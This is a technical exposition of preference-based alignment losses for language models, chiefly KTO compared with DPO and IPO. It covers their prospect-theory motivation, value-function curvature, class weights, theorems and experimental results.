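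The parameter values are less certain than the pattern. To risk $100 on a coin toss, students wanted a median of $202 for winning, but the formula with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 gives about $251. When students faced the same problem in two sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. The λ of 2.25 is the median of one small sample, and it is a little high. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102.

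### What makes a loss human-aware

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, carried the value function over to language models. In place of dollars they put the implied reward of an answer. They call a loss human-aware (a HALO) if a designer can build it in four steps:

1. Compute the implied reward of an answer, multiplied by a fixed scaling factor if desired.
2. Subtract a reference point, which is the average implied reward over some set of comparison answers.
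3. Pass the difference through a value function that never decreases.
4. Multiply by a non-zero coefficient, average over the data and add a constant.

The comparison answers may depend on the policy and the reference model, but the designer must fix everything else in advance. This allows a quick test: if the policy and the reference model are the same, every implied reward is zero, so the loss must be the same no matter which model is used. Ordinary imitation training fails this test because its loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the text.

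DPO passes. In its loss, the scaling factor is β, the only comparison answer is the rejected one, the value function is v(z) = log σ(z), and the coefficient is −1. When the policy equals the reference model, the loss is log 2 for any model. (The paper's proof says 0, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

DPO's value function is loss-averse, although Rafailov and colleagues derived it without drawing on psychology. Starting from z = 0, a gain of 1 raises the value by 0.38 and a loss of 1 lowers it by 0.62. A gain of 3 raises it by 0.64 and a loss of 3 lowers it by 2.36. The asymmetry grows with the size of the change because gains can add at most 0.69, while losses can lower the value without limit.

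The definition of a HALO is loose, however, so meeting it is only weak evidence that a loss resembles human judgement. It requires neither curvature nor loss aversion, so a straight line qualifies as a value function. The proof that PPO's clipped loss is a HALO relies on the freedom to choose the comparison answers. The average implied reward is never negative over the policy's answers and never positive over the reference model's answers, so some mixture of the two has an average of exactly zero. With that mixture as the comparison set, the reference point is zero and drops out of the loss. *Humanline* (2025) extends the family to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a successor of PPO, and describes these losses as differing only in the shape of the value function and the choice of comparison answers.

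Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether belonging to the HALO family matters. They trained seven models of between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters with two HALOs (DPO and an offline version of PPO) and two losses outside the family, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The HALOs did at least as well as the other losses at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. The offline PPO used no reward model, just +1 for chosen answers and −1 for rejected ones, and it matched DPO on every model except the largest. This suggests that the labels need to carry little information. The experiment is weaker evidence that being a HALO helps, since the two losses on each side differ in many other ways, and the researchers themselves say that the value of being a HALO is hard to establish.

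### Deriving KTO step by step

DPO needs pairs of answers, while KTO learns from single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO's derivation starts from the prospect-theory formula and changes almost every part of it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues first replace the power function with the logistic function σ(βz), because the power function's exponent makes training numerically unstable. The slope of z^0.88 is 0.88 / z^0.12, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. Every example starts at z = 0, because the policy equals the reference model when training begins. The logistic function also flattens in both directions from zero, but its slope is finite everywhere. A larger β makes the value level off sooner. In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty, whereas in KTO it is part of the value function, though in practice it has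 a similar effect on how far the policy drifts.

Next comes the reference point. With no rejected answer to compare against, the researchers assume that a person judges an answer relative to everything the model might have written. The average implied reward over the policy's own answers is, by definition, the KL divergence:

z₀ = KL(π ‖ π₀)

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each 50%. If training raises the desirable answer to 90%, its implied reward is 0.59 nats and the KL divergence is 0.37, so the reward exceeds the reference point by 0.22. At 99%, the implied reward is 0.68 but the divergence is 0.64, so the margin is only 0.05. In general, if the policy gives the answer probability p, the margin is (1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p)), a formula that *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives when it applies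 KTO to a binary classifier. Raising an answer's probability therefore eventually reduces the margin. Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition is that the policy has to learn what specifically makes an answer good, so that it can raise the reward without raising the divergence. But the training code treats z₀ as a constant within each update, so the gradient doesn't directly include the effect of rising divergence.

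Measuring the divergence exactly requires sampling from the policy, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from mismatched answers in the same batch. The code pairs prompt 1 with answer 2, prompt 2 with answer 3, and so on, and the last prompt with answer 1. It averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four pairs have implied rewards of 3, −1, 4 and 2, the reference point is 2 for all four examples. If the rewards are −3, −1, 1 and −1, the average is −1 and the reference point is 0.

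Matched answers would make a worse baseline, because labellers have often singled them out as especially good or bad. Mismatched answers still give a biased estimate, as the researchers acknowledge. They add that people's own reference points are biased too, towards answers they have judged recently, but this analogy is not evidence that the two biases are alike. They also say that developers can set the estimate to zero from the start if they have already trained the model to imitate the desirable answers and use that model as the reference, because the estimate quickly approaches zero in that case.

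The last step replaces λ with two weights, λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones, both 1 by default. If u is the implied reward, the loss on one example is

λ_D · [1 − σ(β(u − z₀))] for a desirable answer

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u))] for an undesirable answer

The sign flips in the second line because training should make undesirable answers less likely. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same form of this loss for models that write code.

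Developers who have only preference pairs can split each one into a desirable and an undesirable example. This treats the rejected answer as bad, though a person choosing between two excellent answers may not think it is. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption naive, but they split pairs this way in most of their experiments, and KTO matched or beat DPO in them.

The table gives KTO's value and slope for a desirable answer with β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, next to the slope of DPO's value function. The slope measures how strongly training on an example affects that example's log-probability. KTO measures the distance from the KL reference point, while DPO measures it from the rejected answer's implied reward.

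| Distance from the reference point | KTO value | KTO slope | DPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 nats | 0.047 | 0.0045 | 0.0953 |
| −5 nats | 0.378 | 0.0235 | 0.0622 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| 5 nats | 0.622 | 0.0235 | 0.0378 |
| 30 nats | 0.953 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |

At +30 nats, DPO and KTO both give an example little weight because the policy has already learned it. DPO gives the most weight to the examples that the policy gets most wrong, such as those at −30 nats, whereas KTO gives them little.

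KTO's curve also bends far more than the human one. Between 5 and 30 units above the reference point, the slope of z^0.88 falls by 19%, while KTO's falls by 81%. A distance of 30 nats is not extreme, because the implied reward of an answer adds up over its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A 500-token answer reaches it if training raises each token's log-probability by 0.06 on average, so long answers reach the flat part of the curve much sooner than short ones.

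### Why KTO's weights are not loss aversion

In prospect theory, λ depends on whether an outcome falls above or below the reference point, so the value function has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps by a factor of 2.25. KTO's weights depend on the label instead, so its value function has no kink. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 2.25, the slope at 5 nats above or below the reference point is 0.0235 for a desirable answer and 0.053 for an undesirable one. These are ordinary class weights, which make one category of example count more, and developers also use them when they have many more examples of one label than of the other.

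Ethayarajh and colleagues discuss the mismatch. Their justification is that by the end of training, all desirable answers should lie above the reference point and all undesirable ones below it. Label and side would then coincide, and the weights would do the job of λ. During training they don't coincide, and the researchers suggest that a later method could give a desirable answer a higher weight while it is below the reference point. One way to write such a function, for a desirable answer at distance z, is

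v(z) = σ(βz) − ½ for z ≥ 0, and λ · [σ(βz) − ½] for z < 0

With β = 0.1 and λ = 2.25, the slope is 0.025 just above zero and 0.056 just below it, so the curve has a kink at zero. The paper leaves the design of such schemes to future work.

With its default weights, KTO has no loss aversion, unlike DPO. Moving 5 nats up or down from the reference point changes KTO's value by the same 0.122. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), which builds a version of KTO for pairs, describes the original's sigmoid as encoding loss aversion because it saturates asymmetrically. This can't be right for equal weights, because the sigmoid is symmetric around the reference point.

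The analogy is also loose in a more basic way, because someone offered a gamble can see the dollars at stake, while a labeller sees an answer but not how much training has raised its log-probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that a value function fitted to monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people perceive the quality of text, and they ask which function would describe that perception better.

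Learning from single labels can also be justified without psychology. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains a classifier to tell thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones, using β times the implied reward as the classifier's score. Let a be the score for the chosen answer of a pair and b the score for the rejected one. The classifier's loss on the two is −log σ(a) − log σ(−b). Multiplying out the denominators shows that σ(a) · σ(−b) is always smaller than σ(a − b), so the classifier's loss is always larger than DPO's loss on the same pair, −log σ(a − b). Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even if the classifier never sees the two answers together.

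Like DPO's loss, the classifier's loss keeps a steep slope on hard examples. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which compares the classifier method with KTO, says that the method preserves informative gradients across samples. With β = 0.1, the slope of the classifier's loss on a desirable answer 30 nats below zero is 0.095, about 21 times that of KTO's loss.

KTO's flat tails have a statistical justification of their own. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for pairs in which the loss for a label and the loss for the opposite label add up to a constant. KTO with equal weights has this property as well, for a fixed reference point. Suppose someone flips each label with probability e. If the loss under the correct label is L, the loss under the wrong one is 1 − L, and the average is

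(1 − e) · L + e · (1 − L) = (1 − 2e) · L + e

Flipping 20% of the labels at random scales this symmetric loss by 0.6 and adds 0.2, but the best policy stays the same. DPO's loss lacks this property because one badly wrong label can increase it by any amount. However, this symmetric loss isn't convex, so training could in principle get stuck. Zhou and colleagues show that theories of human choice are compatible with non-convex losses for training on pairs, which removes one theoretical objection but not the practical difficulty.

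### What the theorems about KTO establish

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer three theoretical results to explain why KTO can match DPO with weaker data. The latest version of the paper revises the proofs and states more carefully the conditions on which the results depend.

**Extreme examples stop counting.** The gradient of the loss on a single example has size

λ · β · σ(βz) · [1 − σ(βz)] · ‖gradient of log π(y|x)‖

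where z is the distance from the reference point and λ is the weight for the example's label. As z goes to plus or minus infinity, the product of the two σ terms goes to zero, and so does the whole expression, provided that the last factor stays bounded. With β = 0.1, an example 30 nats away has 18% of the influence of one at the reference point, and an example 100 nats away has almost none.

If the policy gives a very low probability to an answer labelled desirable, the label may be wrong, and ignoring the example then helps. But the answer may also be correct and hard to learn. The loss treats both cases the same way, so KTO can underfit, failing to learn difficult behaviour that the data contain. The researchers suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. Lowering β weakens the protection against wrong labels just as much, because with β = 0.01 an example 30 nats from the reference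 point keeps 98% of the influence it would have there, whether or not its label is correct.

**Preference probabilities don't determine values.** Adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities and the best policy unchanged, but it can change how much people value the answers. Suppose two answers score 2 and 1, the reference point is 0 and β is 0.1. The logistic value function gives them values of 0.55 and 0.52. If both scores rise by 30, both values become about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

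The theorem assumes a logistic value function and a reference point that stays fixed when the scores shift. The result depends on the second assumption. If the reference point were an average of the same scores, as the definition of a HALO suggests, it would also rise by 30 and the values would not change. The theorem correctly identifies information that comparisons leave out, but it doesn't show that KTO recovers it. The researchers say only that the result may help explain why people favoured KTO over DPO by a wider margin than GPT-4 did. A thumbs-up does show that an answer met some standard, which a comparison cannot show, but that advantage disappears when developers make the labels by splitting pairs.

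**Contradictory labels favour the majority.** Suppose a share p of labellers, more than half, prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. The best DPO policy satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π₀(A) / π₀(B)

so DPO can still end up favouring B if the reference model favoured B strongly enough. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the first factor is about 58, and the reference model would have to prefer B by more than 58 to 1. With p = 0.51 the factor is only 1.5. KTO behaves differently. If the two weights are equal, A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference point stays fixed during each update, then every KTO update raises the probability of A relative to B.

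Ethayarajh and colleagues count this in KTO's favour, but it also has drawbacks. When DPO still favours B, the KL penalty is working as intended, by letting the reference model outweigh weak evidence. The theorem also compares DPO's final policy with a single step of KTO. Since that step favours A whatever the current policy, the loss has no stopping point, and endless training on a 51% majority would give A nearly all the probability. DPO with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability would stop with A at 60%. The researchers also warn that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

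The proof requires equal weights, so the guarantee no longer holds if a developer adds the textbook amount of loss aversion to KTO. With λ_D = 1, λ_U = 2.25 and 60% of labellers preferring A, the thumbs-down on A from the other 40% outweighs the thumbs-up from the majority by 0.9 to 0.6 in the proof's formula, and the loss pushes both answers down. If the reference model gives B more than 76% of the probability, the first update moves the policy further towards B, against the majority.

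The paper also presents the theorem as showing that KTO handles intransitive feedback better, but the theorem covers only opposite votes on one pair, not cycles among three or more answers. The researchers' practical advice is more cautious. They recommend KTO for data that come as single labels, especially if one label is much rarer, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

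### Curving the preference probability

A designer can also add curvature at a different place, to the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call their general objective ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimization). It looks for the policy that maximises

average Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

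where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the model that produced the training data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases.

The standard method corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the usual one, a score with a KL penalty. Reward-model training, DPO and this version of ΨPO therefore have the same best policy if Bradley–Terry holds.

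Log-odds give heavy weight to near-unanimity. Raising the share of people who prefer an answer from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though fewer than one person in a hundred changes their mind. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the best policy never writes the losing answer for any finite penalty weight β.

Labellers in a small sample often all agree, even though the wider population rarely does. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model accidentally protects against this, because it never fits the infinite scores that unanimous labels imply. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

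Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets Ψ(q) = q. An answer's score is then its average chance of being preferred, which can't exceed 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO in the same way, as the standard objective with this average in place of the reward. The two methods' best policies are easy to compare when a prompt has two answers, A and B, that are sampled equally often in the data. For this case, the table gives the gap between the implied rewards of A and B with β = 0.1.

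| Share preferring A | DPO gap | IPO gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 99% | 46.0 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 nats |

Part of the difference is scale. Near an even split, DPO moves the policy four times as far as IPO for the same β, so a fair comparison would use a β of about 0.4 for DPO. The gap at 80% would then be 3.5 nats, close to IPO's. But it would still be 11.5 at 99% and have no limit at 100%, so no choice of β makes the two methods agree. IPO also doesn't guarantee a cautious policy. If everyone prefers A and the reference model gives each answer 50%, IPO gives A a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1 but 99.3% at β = 0.1.

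Like DPO, IPO can train directly on recorded pairs. For an ordered pair of answers, the loss asks the implied-reward gap to equal 1/β if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Each recorded pair can go in either order, which gives the gap two targets, 1/β and 0. The best compromise is halfway between them, so the loss becomes

( [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected] − 1/(2β) )²

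With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats, so training widens a gap of 3 and narrows a gap of 8. DPO would keep widening the gap in both cases, but more and more gently. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise argues that DPO's implicit reward has no bound and can overwhelm the KL term, whereas IPO's preferences are bounded.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. In one, they recorded a single label for each pair of answers, and the labels ranked the three answers consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on the top-ranked answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

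Another of their toy problems is harder to interpret. Answer D beats each of the other three 75% of the time. Answer A beats B 99% of the time, but loses to C and D 75% of the time. The researchers report that IPO chose D and DPO chose A at β = 0.1, and they attribute this to A's 99% win rate against B. But IPO's score is a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores also rank answers by Borda count if labellers see every pair equally often. D's average win rate is well above A's, so DPO's optimal policy should also choose D. The reported difference probably comes from how the experiment sampled its pairs or how far training had progressed.

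For the same reason, IPO is limited in how it can handle cyclic preferences. It doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* credits it with handling non-transitive preferences, but it still reduces each answer to one number, its average win rate. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three have the same average. IPO then leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged, which is reasonable but means the policy learns nothing from the cycle.

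The choice of Ψ can change which answer ranks highest. In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) prove that the best policy depends on Ψ and the reference model, and they object that a choice made for mathematical convenience shouldn't determine how a model behaves. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. B ranks first under the identity function because its average win rate is 70%, compared with 69.5% for A. Log-odds give much more weight to A's near-certain win over C, so A then ranks first, with an average of 2.1 to B's 0.9. This reversal can't happen if Bradley–Terry holds, because the answer with the higher score then does better against every rival, and any increasing Ψ preserves that order. In that case, Ψ affects only how far the policy moves. Li and colleagues avoid the choice by showing the policy the rival answer during training. In theory,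 this makes the best policy independent of Ψ, but a deployed model has to answer without seeing a rival.

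## Setting curvature and loss aversion, and what the settings change

A developer who uses KTO has to choose β, which sets how soon the value function flattens, and the weights λ_D and λ_U for desirable and undesirable answers. The learning rate and batch size also need care. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments estimated curvature and loss aversion in people, but the settings that train the best models are different, and they give more weight to gains than to losses, while people do the opposite.

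### Choosing the settings

The main sources of advice are Ethayarajh and colleagues and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in TRL, an open-source training library.

**Class weights** come first because they depend only on the number of desirable answers, n_D, and undesirable answers, n_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

λ_D · n_D / (λ_U · n_U) between 1 and 1.5

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable answers. With both weights at 1, the undesirable answers would carry 91% of the weight. If λ_U stays at 1, the ratio is λ_D/10, so λ_D should be between 10 and 15 to keep the ratio between 1:1 and 3:2. Hugging Face sets the upper limit at 4:3, which lowers the maximum λ_D to 13.3. If the counts were reversed, λ_D could stay at 1 and λ_U would be between 6.7 and 10 under the 3:2 limit.

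The range comes from trial and error. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced samples of three human preference datasets, whichever label was rarer, while 1:1 was best on UltraFeedback.

**β** can usually start at 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already learned to imitate the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is already strong. For Llama-3 8B, they recommend 0.05 after imitation training, 0.1 without it, and 0.25 for the version that Meta trained as an assistant. An example has half its maximum influence 18 nats from the reference point at β = 0.1, and 3.5 nats from it at β = 0.5. The best β for DPO doesn't necessarily suit KTO.

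**The learning rate** affects the result more than any other setting. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, because KTO's rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be smaller. Their default is 5 × 10⁻⁶, against 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Hugging Face advises most users to stay at or below 1 × 10⁻⁶ when β is 0.1, and to go lower when β is lower. A likely reason is that a low β delays the flattening that would otherwise slow training. If the rate is too high for a particular model, the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable answers both fall, whereas ideally only those of undesirable answers do. A developer can therefore start at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and raise the rate as long as the rewards of desirable answers don't fall.

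**Batch size** matters because KTO estimates its reference point from mismatched prompts and answers in the same batch. Hugging Face recommends processing at least 4 examples at once and using 16 to 128 per update. Accumulating gradients over many tiny batches doesn't improve this estimate, because the code computes it separately for each batch. Imbalanced data are another reason to avoid small batches. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, a random batch of 32 contains about three desirable answers, and 5% of batches contain none. Splitting preference pairs doubles the number of examples, so *Humanline* doubles KTO's batch size to give it as many updates as DPO.

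### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. In an earlier comparison on the same models, human-aware losses had shown a significant advantage only at 13 billion parameters and above. Up to 7 billion, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to imitation training, so results from the small models are little help in judging which loss is better.

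After imitation training, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without imitation training, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and make up whole conversations, while KTO alone kept answers at about their original length. KTO probably didn't benefit from favourable tuning, because the team used DPO's default learning rate for every method unless they stated otherwise.

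The most striking result is on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where Zephyr-β-SFT, a model based on Mistral-7B, scored 53.5 after one pass through UltraFeedback with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 52.6 and 44.1. The two methods were within a point of each other on general knowledge and programming. KTO did worse on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against DPO's 36.5 and the starting model's 36.3.

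Every GSM8K score from these runs is a multiple of half a point, which suggests the team used 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 13.5-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but differences of 2 to 4 points could be.

KTO might have benefited from having both answers to each prompt, even though its loss never compares them. To check, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt. On Zephyr this halved the data, but the average over six benchmarks fell only from 39.9 to 39.7, still above DPO's 36.1. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the same restriction removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting Mistral-7B model's answers to the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this test doesn't show which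 of the three is best. Human judges saw a clearer difference between KTO on all the data and DPO, with win rates of 72.9% and 62.1% over 214 comparisons each.

The team also discarded 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B, which produced the 1:10 imbalance described above. With λ_U = 1 and λ_D = 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. Most of the undesirable answers no longer had a matching preferred answer in the data, so KTO's success doesn't depend on the data still containing pairs.

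### What the ablations support

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes. The table shows ablations of KTO on Zephyr and UltraFeedback. Standard KTO sets β to 0.1 and both weights to 1, and λ_U stays at 1 in every ablation. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Version | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
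| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 |
| Concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 |
| Risk-neutral (straight line) | 42.0 | 6.1 | 28.8 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 |
| λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| λ_D = 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores on GSM8K and BBH by about 4 points. This is weak evidence that the reference point helps, since a drop of this size on GSM8K could be chance. In KTO, the reference point controls only where examples start to lose influence.

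The concave version replaces KTO's S-shaped curve with DPO's value function, which stays steep for hard examples. This removed nearly all of KTO's lead over DPO on GSM8K and all of it on BBH. The S-shaped curve's flat lower tail, which limits the effect of hard examples on training, therefore seems to explain most of the lead on these two tests. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* describes the steeper slope as an advantage, but here it lowered scores, at least at this β.

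If the value function is a straight line, every example keeps the same influence however far the policy has moved. The reference point also has no effect, because it shifts the value without changing the slope. Training keeps raising the probability of desirable answers and lowering that of undesirable ones. The BBH score fell to 6.1, although the GSM8K score stayed slightly above DPO's. The collapse on BBH supports using some form of saturation, but it doesn't show that the logistic curve is better than other saturating curves.

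The results support tuning β rather than adopting any particular value. Varying β fifty-fold changed the BBH score by less than 3 points, while the GSM8K score fell sharply only at β = 0.5.

The class weights had larger effects. Halving λ_D lowered the BBH score by 22 points, and doubling it lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. However, λ_D = 1.33, inside the recommended range, did worse on BBH than λ_D = 0.75, outside it. These results support giving desirable and undesirable answers roughly equal total weight on UltraFeedback, but not a general rule that desirable answers should count for more. The best weight also depends on the rest of the loss. A version of KTO without a reference model worked best with λ_D = 1.75, and changing this to 1.5 or 2 lowered GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

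### Later tests and adaptive settings

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, independently tested KTO on Pythia-6.9B. At β = 0.1, the average answer length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training and the win rate fell by 6.64%, so KTO doesn't always keep answers short. Of the β values they tried, 0.03 worked best for KTO. When they tuned β for each method on Mistral-7B, neither KTO nor DPO did best on every benchmark.

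They also tested a more extreme imbalance than the 2024 experiments. With 99% of the undesirable answers removed, KTO's win rate was 48.33%. With 99% of the desirable answers removed, it was 22.56%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. At this imbalance, the recommended λ_D would be between 100 and 150, to balance about 1,700 desirable answers against some 170,000 undesirable ones. The failure is evidence against the weighting rule only if the training run followed it, but it shows that success at 1:10 doesn't guarantee success at 1:100.

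Other researchers have varied KTO's settings within a dataset. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about cities. They set β to 0.1 for questions about whether a place exists, 0.3 for relations between places, and 0.5 for attributes such as a road's length. Accuracy reached 48.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best fixed β. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 63.8, whereas ordinary KTO left it almost unchanged.

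The improvement doesn't show that each type of question needs its own curvature. Questions about whether a place exists had β = 0.1 in both runs, yet accuracy on them rose from 43.3% to 57.2%. Among the fixed values, attribute questions did best at 0.1, not 0.5. Changing β also changes how much influence an example has, because the gradient near the reference point is proportional to β. At the start of training, an attribute question had five times the influence of a question about existence. A fair test would hold that influence constant while varying the curvature.

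Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, kept KTO's value function but weighted some parts of an answer more than others. They sorted the steps in a model's written reasoning into 15 types, such as retrieval and self-verification, and estimated how often one type follows another in successful or failed reasoning, compared with all reasoning. A step counts for more in the implied reward if the transition leading to it is unusually common in reasoning with the same label. On the SciQ science questions, accuracy rose from 69.3% with ordinary KTO to 70.7% on Qwen3-8B, and from 28.5% to 39.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Imitation training alone reached 36.1% on the second model, so much of the gain there made up for KTO's poor result. The weights come from patterns in the data and have no connection to human loss aversion.

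### Why the recommended weights favour gains

If class weights represented loss aversion, λ would be the total weight on undesirable answers divided by the total weight on desirable ones. The recommended settings would then give a λ between 0.67 and 1. Tversky and Kahneman's value of 2.25 would put λ_D at 4.4 in the 1:10 example, instead of 10 to 15.

Researchers disagree about the human value of λ. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.31 by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, based on 17 studies. It also cites Yechiam and Zeif, who reanalysed the data behind Brown and colleagues' mean of 1.96. For lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, and no ordering, they found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly above 1. Weak loss aversion would make the mismatch much smaller, but even these estimates don't show people giving more weight to gains than to losses.

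Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They expect the opposite weighting to work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output. This is plausible and easy to test, but they don't report testing it. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why a ratio of 4:3 worked best on some datasets and 1:1 on another.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that "undesirable" labels should count for more than "desirable" ones, because an undesirable label rules out a region of possible answers, while a desirable label identifies only one acceptable answer among many. The paper presents KTO's asymmetric weights as support, but KTO's default weights are equal and its recommended weights favour desirable answers, so its success is not evidence for the argument.

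A simpler explanation is that the weights mostly balance the classes. Hugging Face says they both reflect human loss aversion and counter class imbalance, but its advice on setting them fits only the second description. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* calls KTO a variant of logistic regression, in which developers routinely add class weights. The MR-ALIGN candidate data contain 4,830 positive and 2,143 negative examples, a ratio of 2.25. Setting λ_U to 2.25 on these data would only give the two classes equal total weight, though it would look like textbook loss aversion.

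Class balancing explains a ratio of 1:1 but not the extra weight at 4:3. Research on off-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers that a different model wrote, offers a possible reason. Suppose there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, all near the reference point. Let G be the update that makes the good answers more likely and B the update that makes the bad ones more likely. With λ_D = 4/3 and λ_U = 1, training moves the policy in proportion to

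(4/3)G − B = (7/6)(G − B) + (1/6)(G + B)

The first term separates good answers from bad ones. The second imitates the whole dataset, and its coefficient is one-seventh as large. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses AsymRE, a reinforcement learning method that similarly gives successes more weight than failures. The paper shows that this weighting amounts to adding a term that imitates the model that produced the data, which keeps the policy close to the kind of text in the data.

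With the textbook λ of 2.25, the same calculation gives

G − 2.25B = 1.625(G − B) − 0.625(G + B)

The imitation term is now negative, so training pushes the policy away from all the recorded answers, good and bad, and towards unlabelled text, until KTO's flat tails weaken the push.

Experiments give this explanation some support. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that a basic reinforcement learning update made Llama 3 8B much worse at GSM8K as the training data became more off-policy, and attributes the danger to negative examples. KTO with a linear value function makes a similar update. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), AsymRE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO, though GRPO did better on three of them (AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25). Guo and colleagues' method also did badly at first with 1% of the desirable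 answers. A stronger pull towards the reference model raised its win rate to 57.21%, above the 53.37% it had reached with all the data, so the scarcity of good answers was not the method's main obstacle.

The best weighting may differ when the model learns from its own answers. In *EAPO* (2026), which trains models by reinforcement learning to answer open-ended questions, a weight of 5 on negative examples gave the highest reward, though training became unstable. A weight of 5 on positive examples made the answers short, with almost no variety. Penalising a model's own failures corrects mistakes it is currently making, but it may learn little from penalties on another model's failures.

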